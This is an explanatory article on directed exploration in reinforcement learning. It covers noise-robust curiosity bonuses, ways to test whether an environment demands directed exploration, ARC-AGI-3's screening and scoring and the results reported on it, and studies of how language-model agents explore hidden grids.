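That remedy is incomplete, because an agent may control when noise appears but not what it shows. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, added such noise to three MiniGrid tasks. In a KeyCorridor and an ObstructedMaze, all the floor in view changes to new random colours whenever the agent uses the "drop" action. In a seven-room MultiRoom, an added orb changes colour instead, so that the agent can still recognise the green goal tile. The agents received images as observations and never received the task reward. The researchers counted how often the agents happened to solve the task while exploring.

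RND, E3B, two other common bonuses and the product of E3B with ensemble disagreement all fell to almost no successes on all three tasks. One of them, APT, rewards the agent for spreading out its states and had about twice the successes of any other leading method on the ObstructedMaze without noise.

Only the two methods that rewarded disagreement alone, without an episodic factor, kept succeeding. They train five networks to predict what comes next and reward the agent where the predictions differ. If a floor colour is a random number between 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5, which has an average squared error of about 0.083. A prediction-error bonus stays at that level however long the networks train. But all five networks learn to predict 0.5, so the disagreement bonus drops to zero.

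Conditional information gain (CIG) is the newer of the two. It subtracts whatever the agent would already have learned earlier on the same route:

$$r_t = \log\big(\text{disagreement at step } t + \text{noise level} - \text{part explained by earlier steps}\big)$$

An agent that plans to visit the same unfamiliar junction three times gets full credit for only the first visit. CIG had more successes than plain disagreement on all three noisy tasks, and about ten times as many on the seven-room task without noise.

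The protection isn't complete, since plain disagreement did worse on a robot maze with noise than without it. On a button puzzle, the product of E3B and disagreement did better with noise than without it, and beat CIG on the noisy version. Joseph and colleagues can't explain this. Their agents plan with a learned model over only 15 imagined steps, which leaves an episodic bonus like E3B little history to use. Their low scores for E3B therefore don't contradict its good results in ordinary MiniGrid training.

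Another defence is to reward the agent for improving its model instead of for prediction error. Hou and colleagues set the reward to the log of the error expected from the previous version of the model, minus the log of the current version's error. The reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if the error on a door mechanism falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and zero if the error on static stays at 0.8. In noisy image tasks, a 3D maze and Atari games, the method explored more or scored higher than the earlier bonuses they compared it with.

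### Bonuses that prefer a useless display

These experiments leave open whether a bonus fails because the agent learned badly or because the bonus asks for the wrong thing. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, remove the learning problem by calculating which policy earns the most of each bonus. Their example isn't a grid world. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice:

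- It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark.
- It can play with the display, which shows random digits and colours that follow a known rule.

The agent hears the alarm whether or not it inspects. Inspecting gives strictly more information than watching the display, because an agent that knows the display's rule can generate equivalent random output itself. An agent that skips the inspection can't learn the answer by waiting, because the alarm could still ring after any finite silence.

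| What the bonus pays for | Best policy for earning it |
|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations (over at least 64 steps) | Play with the display |
| Surprising observations | Play with the display |
| Influence over future observations ("empowerment") | Play with the display |
| Information gain, with discounting | Inspect |
| Brier gain (squared change in belief), with discounting | Inspect |

The display gives the agent variety, surprise and control, but no information about the machine. The objectives that don't draw the agent to the display measure changes in the agent's belief about which machine it has.

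Here, information gain favours inspecting only if it is discounted. Viteri and colleagues give "never rings" a probability of one half and halve the probability with each further step of delay, so the agent starts with two bits of uncertainty. Inspecting supplies one bit immediately. An agent that only listens also gains two bits on average eventually, because the chance of a late ring becomes negligible, so the two policies tie without a discount. With finitely many possible machines, each with some prior probability, undiscounted information gain and Brier gain always rank a strictly more informative policy higher.

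Rewarding belief change isn't enough by itself, either, because the agent's choice depends on how the change is measured. Suppose there are 16 equally likely machines, described by four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time. If the bonus is the total absolute change in the probabilities, the first option earns $15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875$, while the second earns 1 per bit, for a total of 3, so the agent prefers the option that teaches it less. Information gain gives a bonus of 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, so the agent prefers the one that teaches it more.

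These results concern the best policies for each bonus, so they don't show how a learner would behave during training. A learner might inspect the machine by accident, or fail to find the best policy for its bonus. But the results do show that more training or a better learning algorithm would not stop a count bonus from favouring the display.

### Rewards the agent can't always see

Optimism about untried actions reliably got the agent through the reset chain, but it fails if the agent can't see the rewards it collects. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts next to the small coin. It always receives the reward for a coin it collects, but it sees the amount only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty.

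An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth the maximum. It walks to the nearer one, sees nothing that would lower its estimate, and does the same in the next episode. It never presses the button, since that would only lower the return from a coin it already believes is worth the maximum. A penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin would normally guide the agent there, but it doesn't help here because reaching the small coin is still the quickest way to end the penalties. Thompson sampling can also fail, for the same reason that it didn't use the map in the bus grid.

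Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from reward. At each step, their agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and computes $\log t / N$, where $t$ is the number of steps taken so far and $N$ is the number of times it has tried that pair. If this ratio is above a threshold, the agent heads to that state to try the action. Otherwise, it takes the action it believes is best. It navigates using separate values that predict how soon it can reach each place. It can always learn these values because it can always see where it is. The agent therefore eventually presses the button, whatever it believes about the coins.

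They tested the new method against five others on several small grids with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1, using 100 runs each. When all rewards were visible and the grid was deterministic, plain optimism was the best method, as the theory predicts. When a monitor hid half of the nonzero rewards at random, optimism led to poor policies. In the harder versions, the agent could see a reward only after taking a penalty of 0.2, finding an available expert or carrying out a sequence of penalized actions. Only the new method found the best policy in the large majority of runs across all grids and monitors.

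If some rewards can never be observed, the agent also has to know when to stop trying to observe them. An optimistic bonus that shrinks with each observed reward never shrinks for these, so the agent keeps returning to them, as it would to a noisy television. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, make the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never observed. Pessimism alone would keep it away from rewards that are merely hard to observe, so a second process, interleaved with the first, sends it to observe every reward it can. The combination learned faster than Parisi and colleagues' method on more than four dozen benchmarks. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove that the number of poor decisions grows only polynomially with the size of the task. However, pessimism may make the agent miss a larger reward. For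 example, if one door never reveals its contents and another has gold behind it, the agent takes the gold even when the hidden prize is worth more.

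## How can you test whether an environment demands directed exploration?

An environment demands directed exploration if an agent that explores by chance fails in it and an agent that explores on purpose succeeds with the same amount of experience. You have to test both agents, because a task that defeats random play may be too hard to learn, or hard for reasons unrelated to exploration. The easiest test to run is to let a random agent play for a long time. Other tests strengthen the random agent, vary the size of the task, add an exploration bonus, or reveal information that the task hides. A preview of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of grid games with hidden rules, showed that some of its games were open to random search, and its designers changed how they screened and scored the games.

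### Long random play

Suppose the random policy plays $n$ episodes and never wins. If its true success rate is $p$, that happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that you can't reasonably rule out:

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A policy that never wins in 1,000 episodes could still have a success rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a learner that trains for 100,000 episodes might win 300 times by chance, which is plenty to learn from.

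| Random episodes without a win | Success rate could still be | Chance wins in 100,000 training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | up to 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | up to 1 |

The length of the test therefore has to depend on the training budget. To be fairly sure that a learner will see at most one win by chance, you need to run the random policy for three times as many episodes as the learner will get. At 1,000 steps per second, 300,000 episodes of 100 steps take a little over eight hours.

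A few chance wins can be enough for an agent to learn a task without directed exploration, and a short test of random play can miss them. In the deep-sea problem, the plain actor-critic agent managed depths of up to about 14. At depth 14, random play wins about six times in 100,000 episodes, so a test of 1,000 random episodes would have a 94% chance of seeing no wins. In the corridor task with four corridors of 100 cells and a limit of 700 steps, random play finds the goal once in 13,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes would probably see no wins, but a learner with 100,000 episodes would find the goal about eight times.

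When the layout changes every episode, a random policy's average success rate can also hide a few easy layouts. If the policy wins half the time on one layout in a thousand and never on the rest, its average is 0.05%. A learner with 100,000 episodes gets about 50 wins, all on the easy layouts, and may learn enough from them to do better on the others. It therefore helps to record which layouts the random policy wins on as well as how often it wins.

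If random play wins often, the learner doesn't need directed exploration to find its first rewards, though it may still have to search within each episode, as in the corridor task when the corridors are ten cells long.

### Stronger agents that still explore by chance

The uniformly random policy is a weak baseline because many of its actions have no effect, as in MiniGrid. An agent can avoid some of this waste by learning which actions do nothing in the current view and no longer taking them. The advantage grows quickly with the number of actions the agent must get right in a row. If only three of seven available actions do anything, avoiding the other four makes a given sequence of ten effective actions $(7/3)^{10} \approx 4{,}800$ times more likely. This agent remembers only which actions are useless, so it still doesn't steer towards anything new.

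Another improvement is to repeat each randomly chosen action several times. The forgetful agent that picks a corridor at random and walks to its end is an extreme case of this, and it succeeds far more often than the random walk.

Random weight guessing also makes the agent consistent, because the agent keeps one randomly drawn network for whole episodes. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) drew the weights of thousands of small policy networks at random, ran each network for several episodes without training, and looked at the distribution of scores. Some of the networks scored well on several classic control tasks, and Oller and colleagues concluded that a few popular benchmarks were trivial.

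Testing an environment with randomly guessed network weights can expose weaknesses that random actions miss. In the deep-sea grid, the action that means "right" varies between cells. If it were the same in every cell, a network that happened to give the same output everywhere would have a good chance of opening the chest, while random actions would still need $2^N$ episodes.

GORP, a planner with short lookahead, is a stronger test still. With seven actions, 100 steps per episode, one-step lookahead and 100 episodes per action, it takes 7 million environment steps. If GORP finds a good policy within the learner's budget, random play ranks the actions well enough to find one without directed exploration.

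GORP memorises a plan for one layout, so it can show that random play can reach the reward, but not whether a policy has to search. You can test that by giving the planner a belief about where the goal is. At each step, it samples goal positions consistent with its observations so far and plays randomly from there. In the corridor task, this planner searches systematically. If it also does well on your task, the agent needs a record of where it has looked but probably doesn't need to make detours to gather information.

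### How the cost grows with size

Testing at a single size can be misleading, because a small instance of an exponentially hard task may be quick to solve. It is better to measure exploration time at several sizes. If the time grows polynomially, it increases by a roughly constant factor each time the size doubles, and if it grows exponentially, it does so each time the size increases by a fixed amount.

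We can compare the four-corridor task without a time limit to a version that ends each episode after $7L$ steps, the most a systematic search can need. The table gives the random walk's average number of steps to its first success.

| Corridor length $L$ | No time limit | Limit of $7L$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 700 | about 600 |
| 20 | 2,800 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 70,000 | about 9 million |
| 200 | 280,000 | about 30 billion |

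The versions with and without a step limit look the same at 10 and 20 cells, but the one with a limit becomes exponentially harder over longer distances. So when you vary the size, you also need to choose and report a rule for how the step limit changes with it.

The Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite) includes a test of this kind. Its deep-sea score is the share of grid sizes at which the agent learns faster than the $2^N$ episodes expected of random action. From size 14 upwards, $2^N$ is more than the 10,000 episodes the agent gets. Over those episodes, random play still has a 46% chance of opening the chest at least once at size 14, but only a 1% chance at size 20. Other bsuite experiments test memory, noise and credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a reward), so you can check whether an agent that fails in the deep sea also fails for another reason.

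MDP Playground, a testbed by Rajan, Diaz and colleagues (2023), generates small tasks with separate settings for different kinds of difficulty, including the delay before a reward arrives, the length of the sequence that earns it, the number of sequences that earn a reward, and noise. An experimenter can therefore vary one at a time. Suppose there are eight actions and only one correct sequence. Lengthening the sequence from one action to three cuts the chance of getting it at random from 1 in 8 to 1 in 512. Delaying the reward by a few steps doesn't change that chance, although it may slow learning. If an agent's performance falls in both cases, exploration is probably not its only problem.

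A growth curve for one learner describes only that learner. If the amount of experience a directed agent needs grows just as fast, the task may be hard for all agents.

### The same learner with and without a bonus

The most direct test is to train the same learner with and without an exploration bonus, changing nothing else. If only the version with the bonus learns, the bonus supplied something the task needs, which is usually but not always exploration. For example, the E3B bonus also improved some of Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents when the object they had to remember was in plain view.

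For a fair comparison, the learner without the bonus needs as much tuning as the one with it, including its entropy bonus or $\varepsilon$. A gain may also depend on position counts that the simulator supplied. If the bonus doesn't help, the bonus itself may be the problem, as when it draws the agent to a noisy television, so it is worth trying both an episodic and a global bonus before concluding that the task doesn't need directed exploration.

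Small numbers of runs make this worse. Suppose you train five agents with the bonus and five without, and four of the first group succeed but only one of the second. If the bonus made no difference and five of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, chance would give the bonus group at least four of those successes about one time in ten, and all five one time in 252.

### Revealing the hidden information

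You can also add the hidden information to the agent's observation and see how much better it does. MiniHack's mapped mazes do part of this by showing the agent the layout. In the corridor task, you would tell the agent which corridor holds the goal.

On its own, the gain doesn't tell you much. An agent may do badly without the information because it searches badly, or because nobody could find the information in time. You need a hand-written searcher as a reference. With four corridors of ten cells, a limit of 70 steps and MiniGrid's reward formula, the average rewards are:

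| Agent | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal's corridor | 100% | 0.87 |
| Systematic search | 100% | 0.49 |
| Random corridor, walked to its end | 68% | 0.39 |

The gap of 0.38 between the agent that knows and the systematic one is the unavoidable loss from having to search. The gap of 0.09 between the systematic agent and the forgetful one is the benefit of memory here. Success rates alone wouldn't show the loss from searching, because the agent that knows and the systematic one both always succeed.

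Revealing the goal also helps to tell exploration during training apart from search within an episode, if you compare the same learner on both versions:

| Without a bonus, the learner | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| fails even when it knows where the goal is | It rarely reaches the reward in training, or it can't handle the observations or controls |
| succeeds when it knows, fails when it doesn't | It doesn't search well or doesn't remember |
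| does about equally well either way | The goal isn't really hidden, or the agent finds it on the way |

If the learner fails even when it knows, try a bonus. If that fixes the problem, the difficulty was exploration during training.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its preview

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and the only feedback on progress is completing a level. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a month-long trial with three public and three private games showed that some designs were vulnerable to random search.

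StochasticGoose, which ARC Prize classed as a "smart random" agent, won the preview competition. It trained a small neural network during play to predict which actions would change the picture, and preferred those. In one game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned what was clickable. Its developer, Dries Smit, says in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) that the solution was basically to "brute force actions".

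| Agent | Type | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Smart random | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Smart random | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Smart random | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes programs | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions per level. The score measures efficiency relative to human players, so Fluxonian scored higher than Blind Squirrel despite completing fewer than half as many levels.

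The developer of "Explore It Till You Solve It" later took the agent apart to see which pieces mattered. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, started from a uniformly random agent and added one component at a time, with 4,000 actions per game:

- The random agent solved 9 levels across the six games, 6 of them on the private games. Fluxonian, which had about as many actions, solved 5 private levels.
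- An agent that clicked on objects instead of single cells solved 5 levels of one public game, vc33, and 2 of another, ft09. The full method did no better on those two.
- Preferring untried actions in the current state didn't help, and in one game, as66, it did slightly worse.
- The full method, which keeps a map of all the states it has seen and heads for the nearest untried action, solved 19 levels, including 7 in as66.

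So two of the three public games mostly tested whether the agent clicked on sensible things. Directed exploration helped elsewhere, but only when the agent could plan a route back to what it hadn't tried. This fits Koenig's result that exploring with purely local counts can be as slow as a random walk. But Rudakov and colleagues' method stalled on later levels with very large state spaces, and they note that it would fail under partial observability.

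### Screening the games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tested the 135 games of the full release. Random agents first played each game for up to 50,000 steps to check for trivial games. They then played for 1,000,000 steps, and a game passed only if they beat no level after the first. The first level is a tutorial, and the designers accept that random play sometimes solves it. The designers used another million-step run to check for crashes and other faults.

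A program also built a graph of each level. Each node is a distinct state of the game, including its hidden parts, and each edge is an action. The program merges routes that lead to the same state. You can then calculate the random policy's chance of winning instead of estimating it from samples. If $P_t(s)$ is the chance of winning from state $s$ with $t$ steps left, and action $a$ leads to $s_a$, then

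$$P_t(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a P_{t-1}(s_a)$$

with $P = 1$ at a win and $P = 0$ at a loss. If the graph is too large to finish, setting $P$ to 0 for every unexplored state gives a lower bound, and setting it to 1 gives an upper bound.

The designers rejected levels that a random policy would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. For the tutorial level of ls20, a maze game, the exact chance is 1 in 355. The player has three lives there, so if each life is an independent attempt, a random policy succeeds on about one life in 1,060.

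The million-step run alone couldn't have established this threshold. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, the run contains 10,000 attempts, and no wins in that many could still mean a success rate of up to 3 in 10,000. To establish the threshold, you would need either three million steps without a win or the graph.

Whether one in 10,000 is strict enough depends on how many attempts the agent gets. The official evaluation stops an agent's run on a level after five times as many actions as the human baseline, so a random agent gets very few attempts. But a learner that could practise a level 100,000 times would win about ten times at a rate of one in 10,000.

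A uniform random policy is also a lenient test for games with clicking. Suppose a level needs five correct clicks in a row and shows ten objects of nine cells each. A uniform random click hits the right object about once in 455 tries, so five in a row succeed about once in $2 \times 10^{13}$ attempts. An agent that clicks on objects at random succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. The level could therefore easily pass a test with uniform clicks and still be open to brute force.

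The release defends against such agents in other ways. Smit says the games are much harder, and the timer bar now moves even when an action does nothing, so an agent can no longer spot useless actions by checking whether the picture stayed the same. According to ARC Prize's account of the first prizes in the 2026 competition, the runner-up, Reki, still used a filter to avoid clicking on types of object that never reacted, and it scored 0.87%.

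### Scoring by action efficiency

The score for a level depends on the number of actions the agent used, $a$, and a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the report's text gives a maximum of 115%. Later levels count for more, and an agent can't make up for unsolved levels by being very fast on others. The total score is the average over all games.

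Only actions in the game count toward the score, not thinking. Suppose a level takes 6 actions if you know the rules and the human baseline is 10, so the human used 4 actions to learn the rules. An agent that uses 14 actions to learn them needs 20 in total and scores 25%. One that uses 44 reaches the limit of 50 actions and scores 4%. Random search therefore scores close to zero even when it solves the level.

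The report also compares people's best first attempts with the shortest known solution, and attributes the difference to exploring and learning the rules. This is a version of the test that gives an agent the hidden information, but it uses practised players instead of an informed agent.

### Results

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

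The software around the model, called the harness, makes a large difference. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while a provider adapter also lets it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
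| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The competition for open-source agents is harder to compare with these, because the agents run offline on one GPU with a nine-hour limit. The first mid-year winner scored 1.21%, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026). Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the final with 72.56%. Another strong entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard without a learned exploration policy. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short batches of actions and record which guesses they have confirmed or ruled out, so their exploration is directed without an exploration bonus.

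### Objections to the scoring

The scores have drawn several objections, some of which ARC Prize accepted. At launch, the news site The Decoder pointed out that people and machines weren't scored on the same scale, because the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledges that this baseline allowed luck to affect the score. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the shortest solution out of reach. ARC Prize moved the baseline to the median player and raised the cap for a level from 100% to 115%, which added about half a percentage point to scores.

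Another weakness of the median is that it covers only people who completed the level, and sometimes few did. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each one. In the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. Only 2 of 14 players finished bp35, so the baseline for its last level comes from two people.

A more serious objection is that a low score doesn't have to mean poor exploration. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long histories was enough to triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A model that loses its reasoning after each move may test the same idea twice, like the forgetful agent in the corridor task. The standard harness therefore tests how well a model takes notes as well as how well it explores.

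Other harnesses show similar jumps. *Schema* (Zeng et al., 2026) has the model write the game's rules as a program, check it against everything seen so far and use it to plan. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with its usual coding tools and 99.2% with Schema. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't accept public games as evidence of progress, because they are easier and developers can tune their harnesses on them, but both scores come from the same model on the same games.

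Banwait argues that perception is the bottleneck. On the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without reaching the goal when it received the grid as raw numbers. When it received a picture, it needed 12 to 24. On a harder level, it spent all its actions on objects that did nothing. After Banwait told it what each object was for and how the level worked, it needed 6 actions. These were single trials, so they don't show the average size of the effect.

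The change from numbers to a picture supports Banwait's view, since a model that can't see the walls will bump into them however well it explores. I don't think the second experiment does, because the briefing also contained the rules the player has to discover.

### A checklist

Run these in order, since an early test can save you the later ones:

1. Fix the training budget in episodes, and let the random policy play three times as many, with the same layouts and step limit. If the state space is small enough, calculate its chance of winning instead.
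2. Repeat this with an agent that avoids useless actions and one that repeats its actions. In games with clicking, let it click on objects.
3. Give a planner with short lookahead and random play the same number of steps as the learner.
4. Measure the cost at four or more sizes, with a fixed rule for the step limit.
5. Train one learner with and without a bonus, on the hidden and the revealed version, with ten or more runs of each and equal tuning.
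6. Write a searcher by hand, to check that someone can solve the task within the limit.

The environment demands directed exploration at this budget if the agents in steps 1 to 3 fail and a directed agent succeeds. If the learner without a bonus also succeeds, the task doesn't demand directed exploration during training, though it may still demand search within each episode.

A report on the environment should give:

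- the number of random episodes and wins, and the upper bound on the success rate
- the actions available, the step limit and how it changes with size
- the share of layouts on which random play ever wins
- the results of every run, not just the average
- the scores of the random agent, the hand-written searcher and an agent that knows the hidden information
- the format of the observations, and what the agent can remember between steps
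- anything the bonus takes from the simulator that the agent can't observe

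## Do language model agents explore grid worlds in a directed way?

The strongest language models explore in a directed way, at least in small mazes, but weaker ones often do worse than a random walk. In tests on hidden grids, the best models revealed nearly every cell and reached every goal, while others got stuck in loops that could last more than 100 steps.

Exploration is harder to judge in a language model than in a Q-learner, whose value estimates show whether an action was the greedy choice. With most language models, you see only the actions. The model also has prior knowledge of how such tasks usually go, so it may find something by guessing well instead of searching. If it fails at the task, it may have failed to find what it needed, or found it and not used it.

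### Moves that no sensible strategy would make

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates exploration from an agent's moves alone. The agent moves through a hidden grid, and at each step it learns only what is in its own cell and which directions are open. Some cells hold tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. The agent has to find these cells and complete a goal task. Each task has a random four-character name, such as D7UX, so a model can't infer the order of the tasks from general knowledge. The step limit is three times the number of open cells.

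A task is pending if the agent has found it and met its requirements but has not yet gone back to complete it. The frontier is the set of cells that the agent knows it can enter but hasn't. Together they determine which cells are useful to head for:

| Situation | Useful cells | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | The frontier | Explore |
| The goal task is pending | The goal | Exploit |
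| Only other tasks are pending, no frontier is left | The pending tasks | Exploit |
| Only other tasks are pending, some frontier is left | The pending tasks and the frontier | Either |

A move is an error if it neither enters a useful cell nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces between two useful cells, because every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a stale score, calculated over the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a pending task:

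$$S = \big(|E| - |V| + 1\big) + \sum_{e \in E} \max(m(e) - 2,\, 0) + \sum_{v \in V} \max(m(v) - 2,\, 0)$$

Here $V$ is the set of cells the agent has visited in that stretch, $E$ the set of links between neighbouring cells it has used, and $m$ the number of times it has used each. The first bracket counts closed loops. The sums count only uses after the second, because even a good explorer has to leave a dead end the way it came in. If there are several useful cells, a move that raises $S$ is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

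Take the corridor task with four corridors, A to D, of two cells each. The goal has no requirements, so the agent completes it by stepping on it, and until then it should always explore. Suppose it checks corridor A, finds nothing, and then checks A again:

| Move | Enters or approaches a new cell? | $S$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction to A1 | Enters | 0 | No |
| A1 to A2 | Enters | 0 | No |
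| A2 to A1 | Approaches | 0 | No |
| A1 to junction | Approaches | 0 | No |
| Junction to A1 | Neither | 0 | Yes |
| A1 to A2 | Neither | 0 | Yes |
| A2 to A1 | Approaches | 2 | Yes |
| A1 to junction | Approaches | 3 | Yes |
| Junction to B1 | Enters | 0 | No |

All four moves of the wasted trip are errors, so the exploration error is 4 out of 9, or 44%. On the way in, the agent moves away from every new cell. On the way out, it uses each link for the third time.

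The measure is lenient by design, since it should flag only moves that no reasonable strategy would make. An agent that goes one cell into every corridor, then two cells into each, and so on makes no errors, because every trip ends in a new cell. With four corridors of ten cells, it would need up to 430 steps, while a systematic search would need at most 70. The step limit for this maze is 123, so the agent would never get past the fifth cell of any corridor and would always fail with an exploration error of zero.

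### Results for 13 models

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 216 episodes each. The best models succeeded in every episode. Across models, the logarithm of the exploration error predicted the success rate closely ($R^2 = 0.947$), but the exploitation error did not ($R^2 = 0.006$).

Part of this contrast follows from how the task is built, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found, and wasted moves count against a fixed step limit. An agent that finds very little also has few chances to make exploitation errors, so a low exploitation error can mean either that it used its knowledge well or that it had little knowledge to use. The two correlations might look quite different in a task where the agent finds everything quickly but has to carry out a long plan.

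Agents with the same success rate can explore differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but Gemini explored more in the second half of an episode. Claude tended to head straight for known targets, even when a route through new cells was just as short.

Weaker models did much better when a small program listed, at every step, the cells the agent had visited, the frontier, the known walls, and the tasks it had found, completed or could now complete. All of this information was already in the conversation.

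| Model | Success | Exploration error | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.297 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 with the record | 93% | 0.053 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 52% | 0.172 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with the record | 89% | 0.030 | 68 |

These models could choose a sensible next cell when they had a list of candidates, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in building the list from a long conversation. Telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise unvisited cells also lowered its exploration error and raised its success rate.

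### What the agent's discoveries are worth

Counting wasted moves says nothing about the value of what the agent found. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, measure that value directly. After each episode, a program calculates the best return available to an agent that knows only what this agent has seen so far. If $R$ is the agent's own return, $R^{\text{known}}$ the program's result and $R^*$ the best possible return, then

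$$R^* - R = \underbrace{(R^* - R^{\text{known}})}_{\text{exploration gap}} + \underbrace{(R^{\text{known}} - R)}_{\text{exploitation gap}}$$

In their example, the best possible return is 15. The agent first earns 9, the most it could earn with what it knows, so it misses 6 points for lack of exploration. In the next episode it tries an unfamiliar route and earns only 3, but it discovers enough to make 12 possible. It now misses 12 points, 3 because of what it still doesn't know and 9 because it spent the episode exploring. Its return fell even though its exploration gap, the points it misses because of what it doesn't know, halved from 6 to 3.

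The method needs an environment in which a program can find the best route. Grams and colleagues used mazes and grids of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. The layout stayed the same from episode to episode, and the agent could collect three balls per episode. They told the models to gather information. These are averages over the room grids, with the first two columns in points:

| Agent | Own return | Best return from what it found | Rooms visited |
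|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 3.1 | 14.2 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 14.2 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 | 15.0 | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.9 | 16.1 | 67% |
| Mistral Large | 13.9 | 19.2 | 79% |
| o1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 88% |

GPT-4o earned almost four times as much as the random walk, but what it discovered was worth no more than what the random walk discovered. Only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had clearly smaller exploration gaps than the random walk. The other models kept returning to the first good balls they had found. All of these models date from 2024, and a grid of rooms without traps suits a random walk, so the comparison is better evidence of how these models behave than of how difficult the task is.

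### Loops in text mazes

Directed exploration is easier if the environment records what the agent has seen. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tests nine models on three fixed layouts, with 13 runs each. The model receives a 19 by 21 grid as text, with a question mark for every unseen cell. Each move reveals the 5 by 5 patch around the agent, and revealed cells stay visible. The model picks one move at a time, without writing code, and has 400 steps to uncover the grid. The table shows the share of the grid that some of the models revealed when the prompt contained no worked examples.

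| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 53.7% | 45.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 89.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 99.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.5% | 99.0% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.7% | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.9% | 16.1% | 16.0% |

Six of the nine models revealed less of the map than the random walk on the easy and medium layouts. They tended to move up and to the right, which trapped them in corners that a random walk would soon have left. Each prompt contained only the current map and the previous one, because longer histories had made the looping worse. But an agent that always walks to the nearest question mark it can reach needs only the current map, so the models had enough information to avoid looping.

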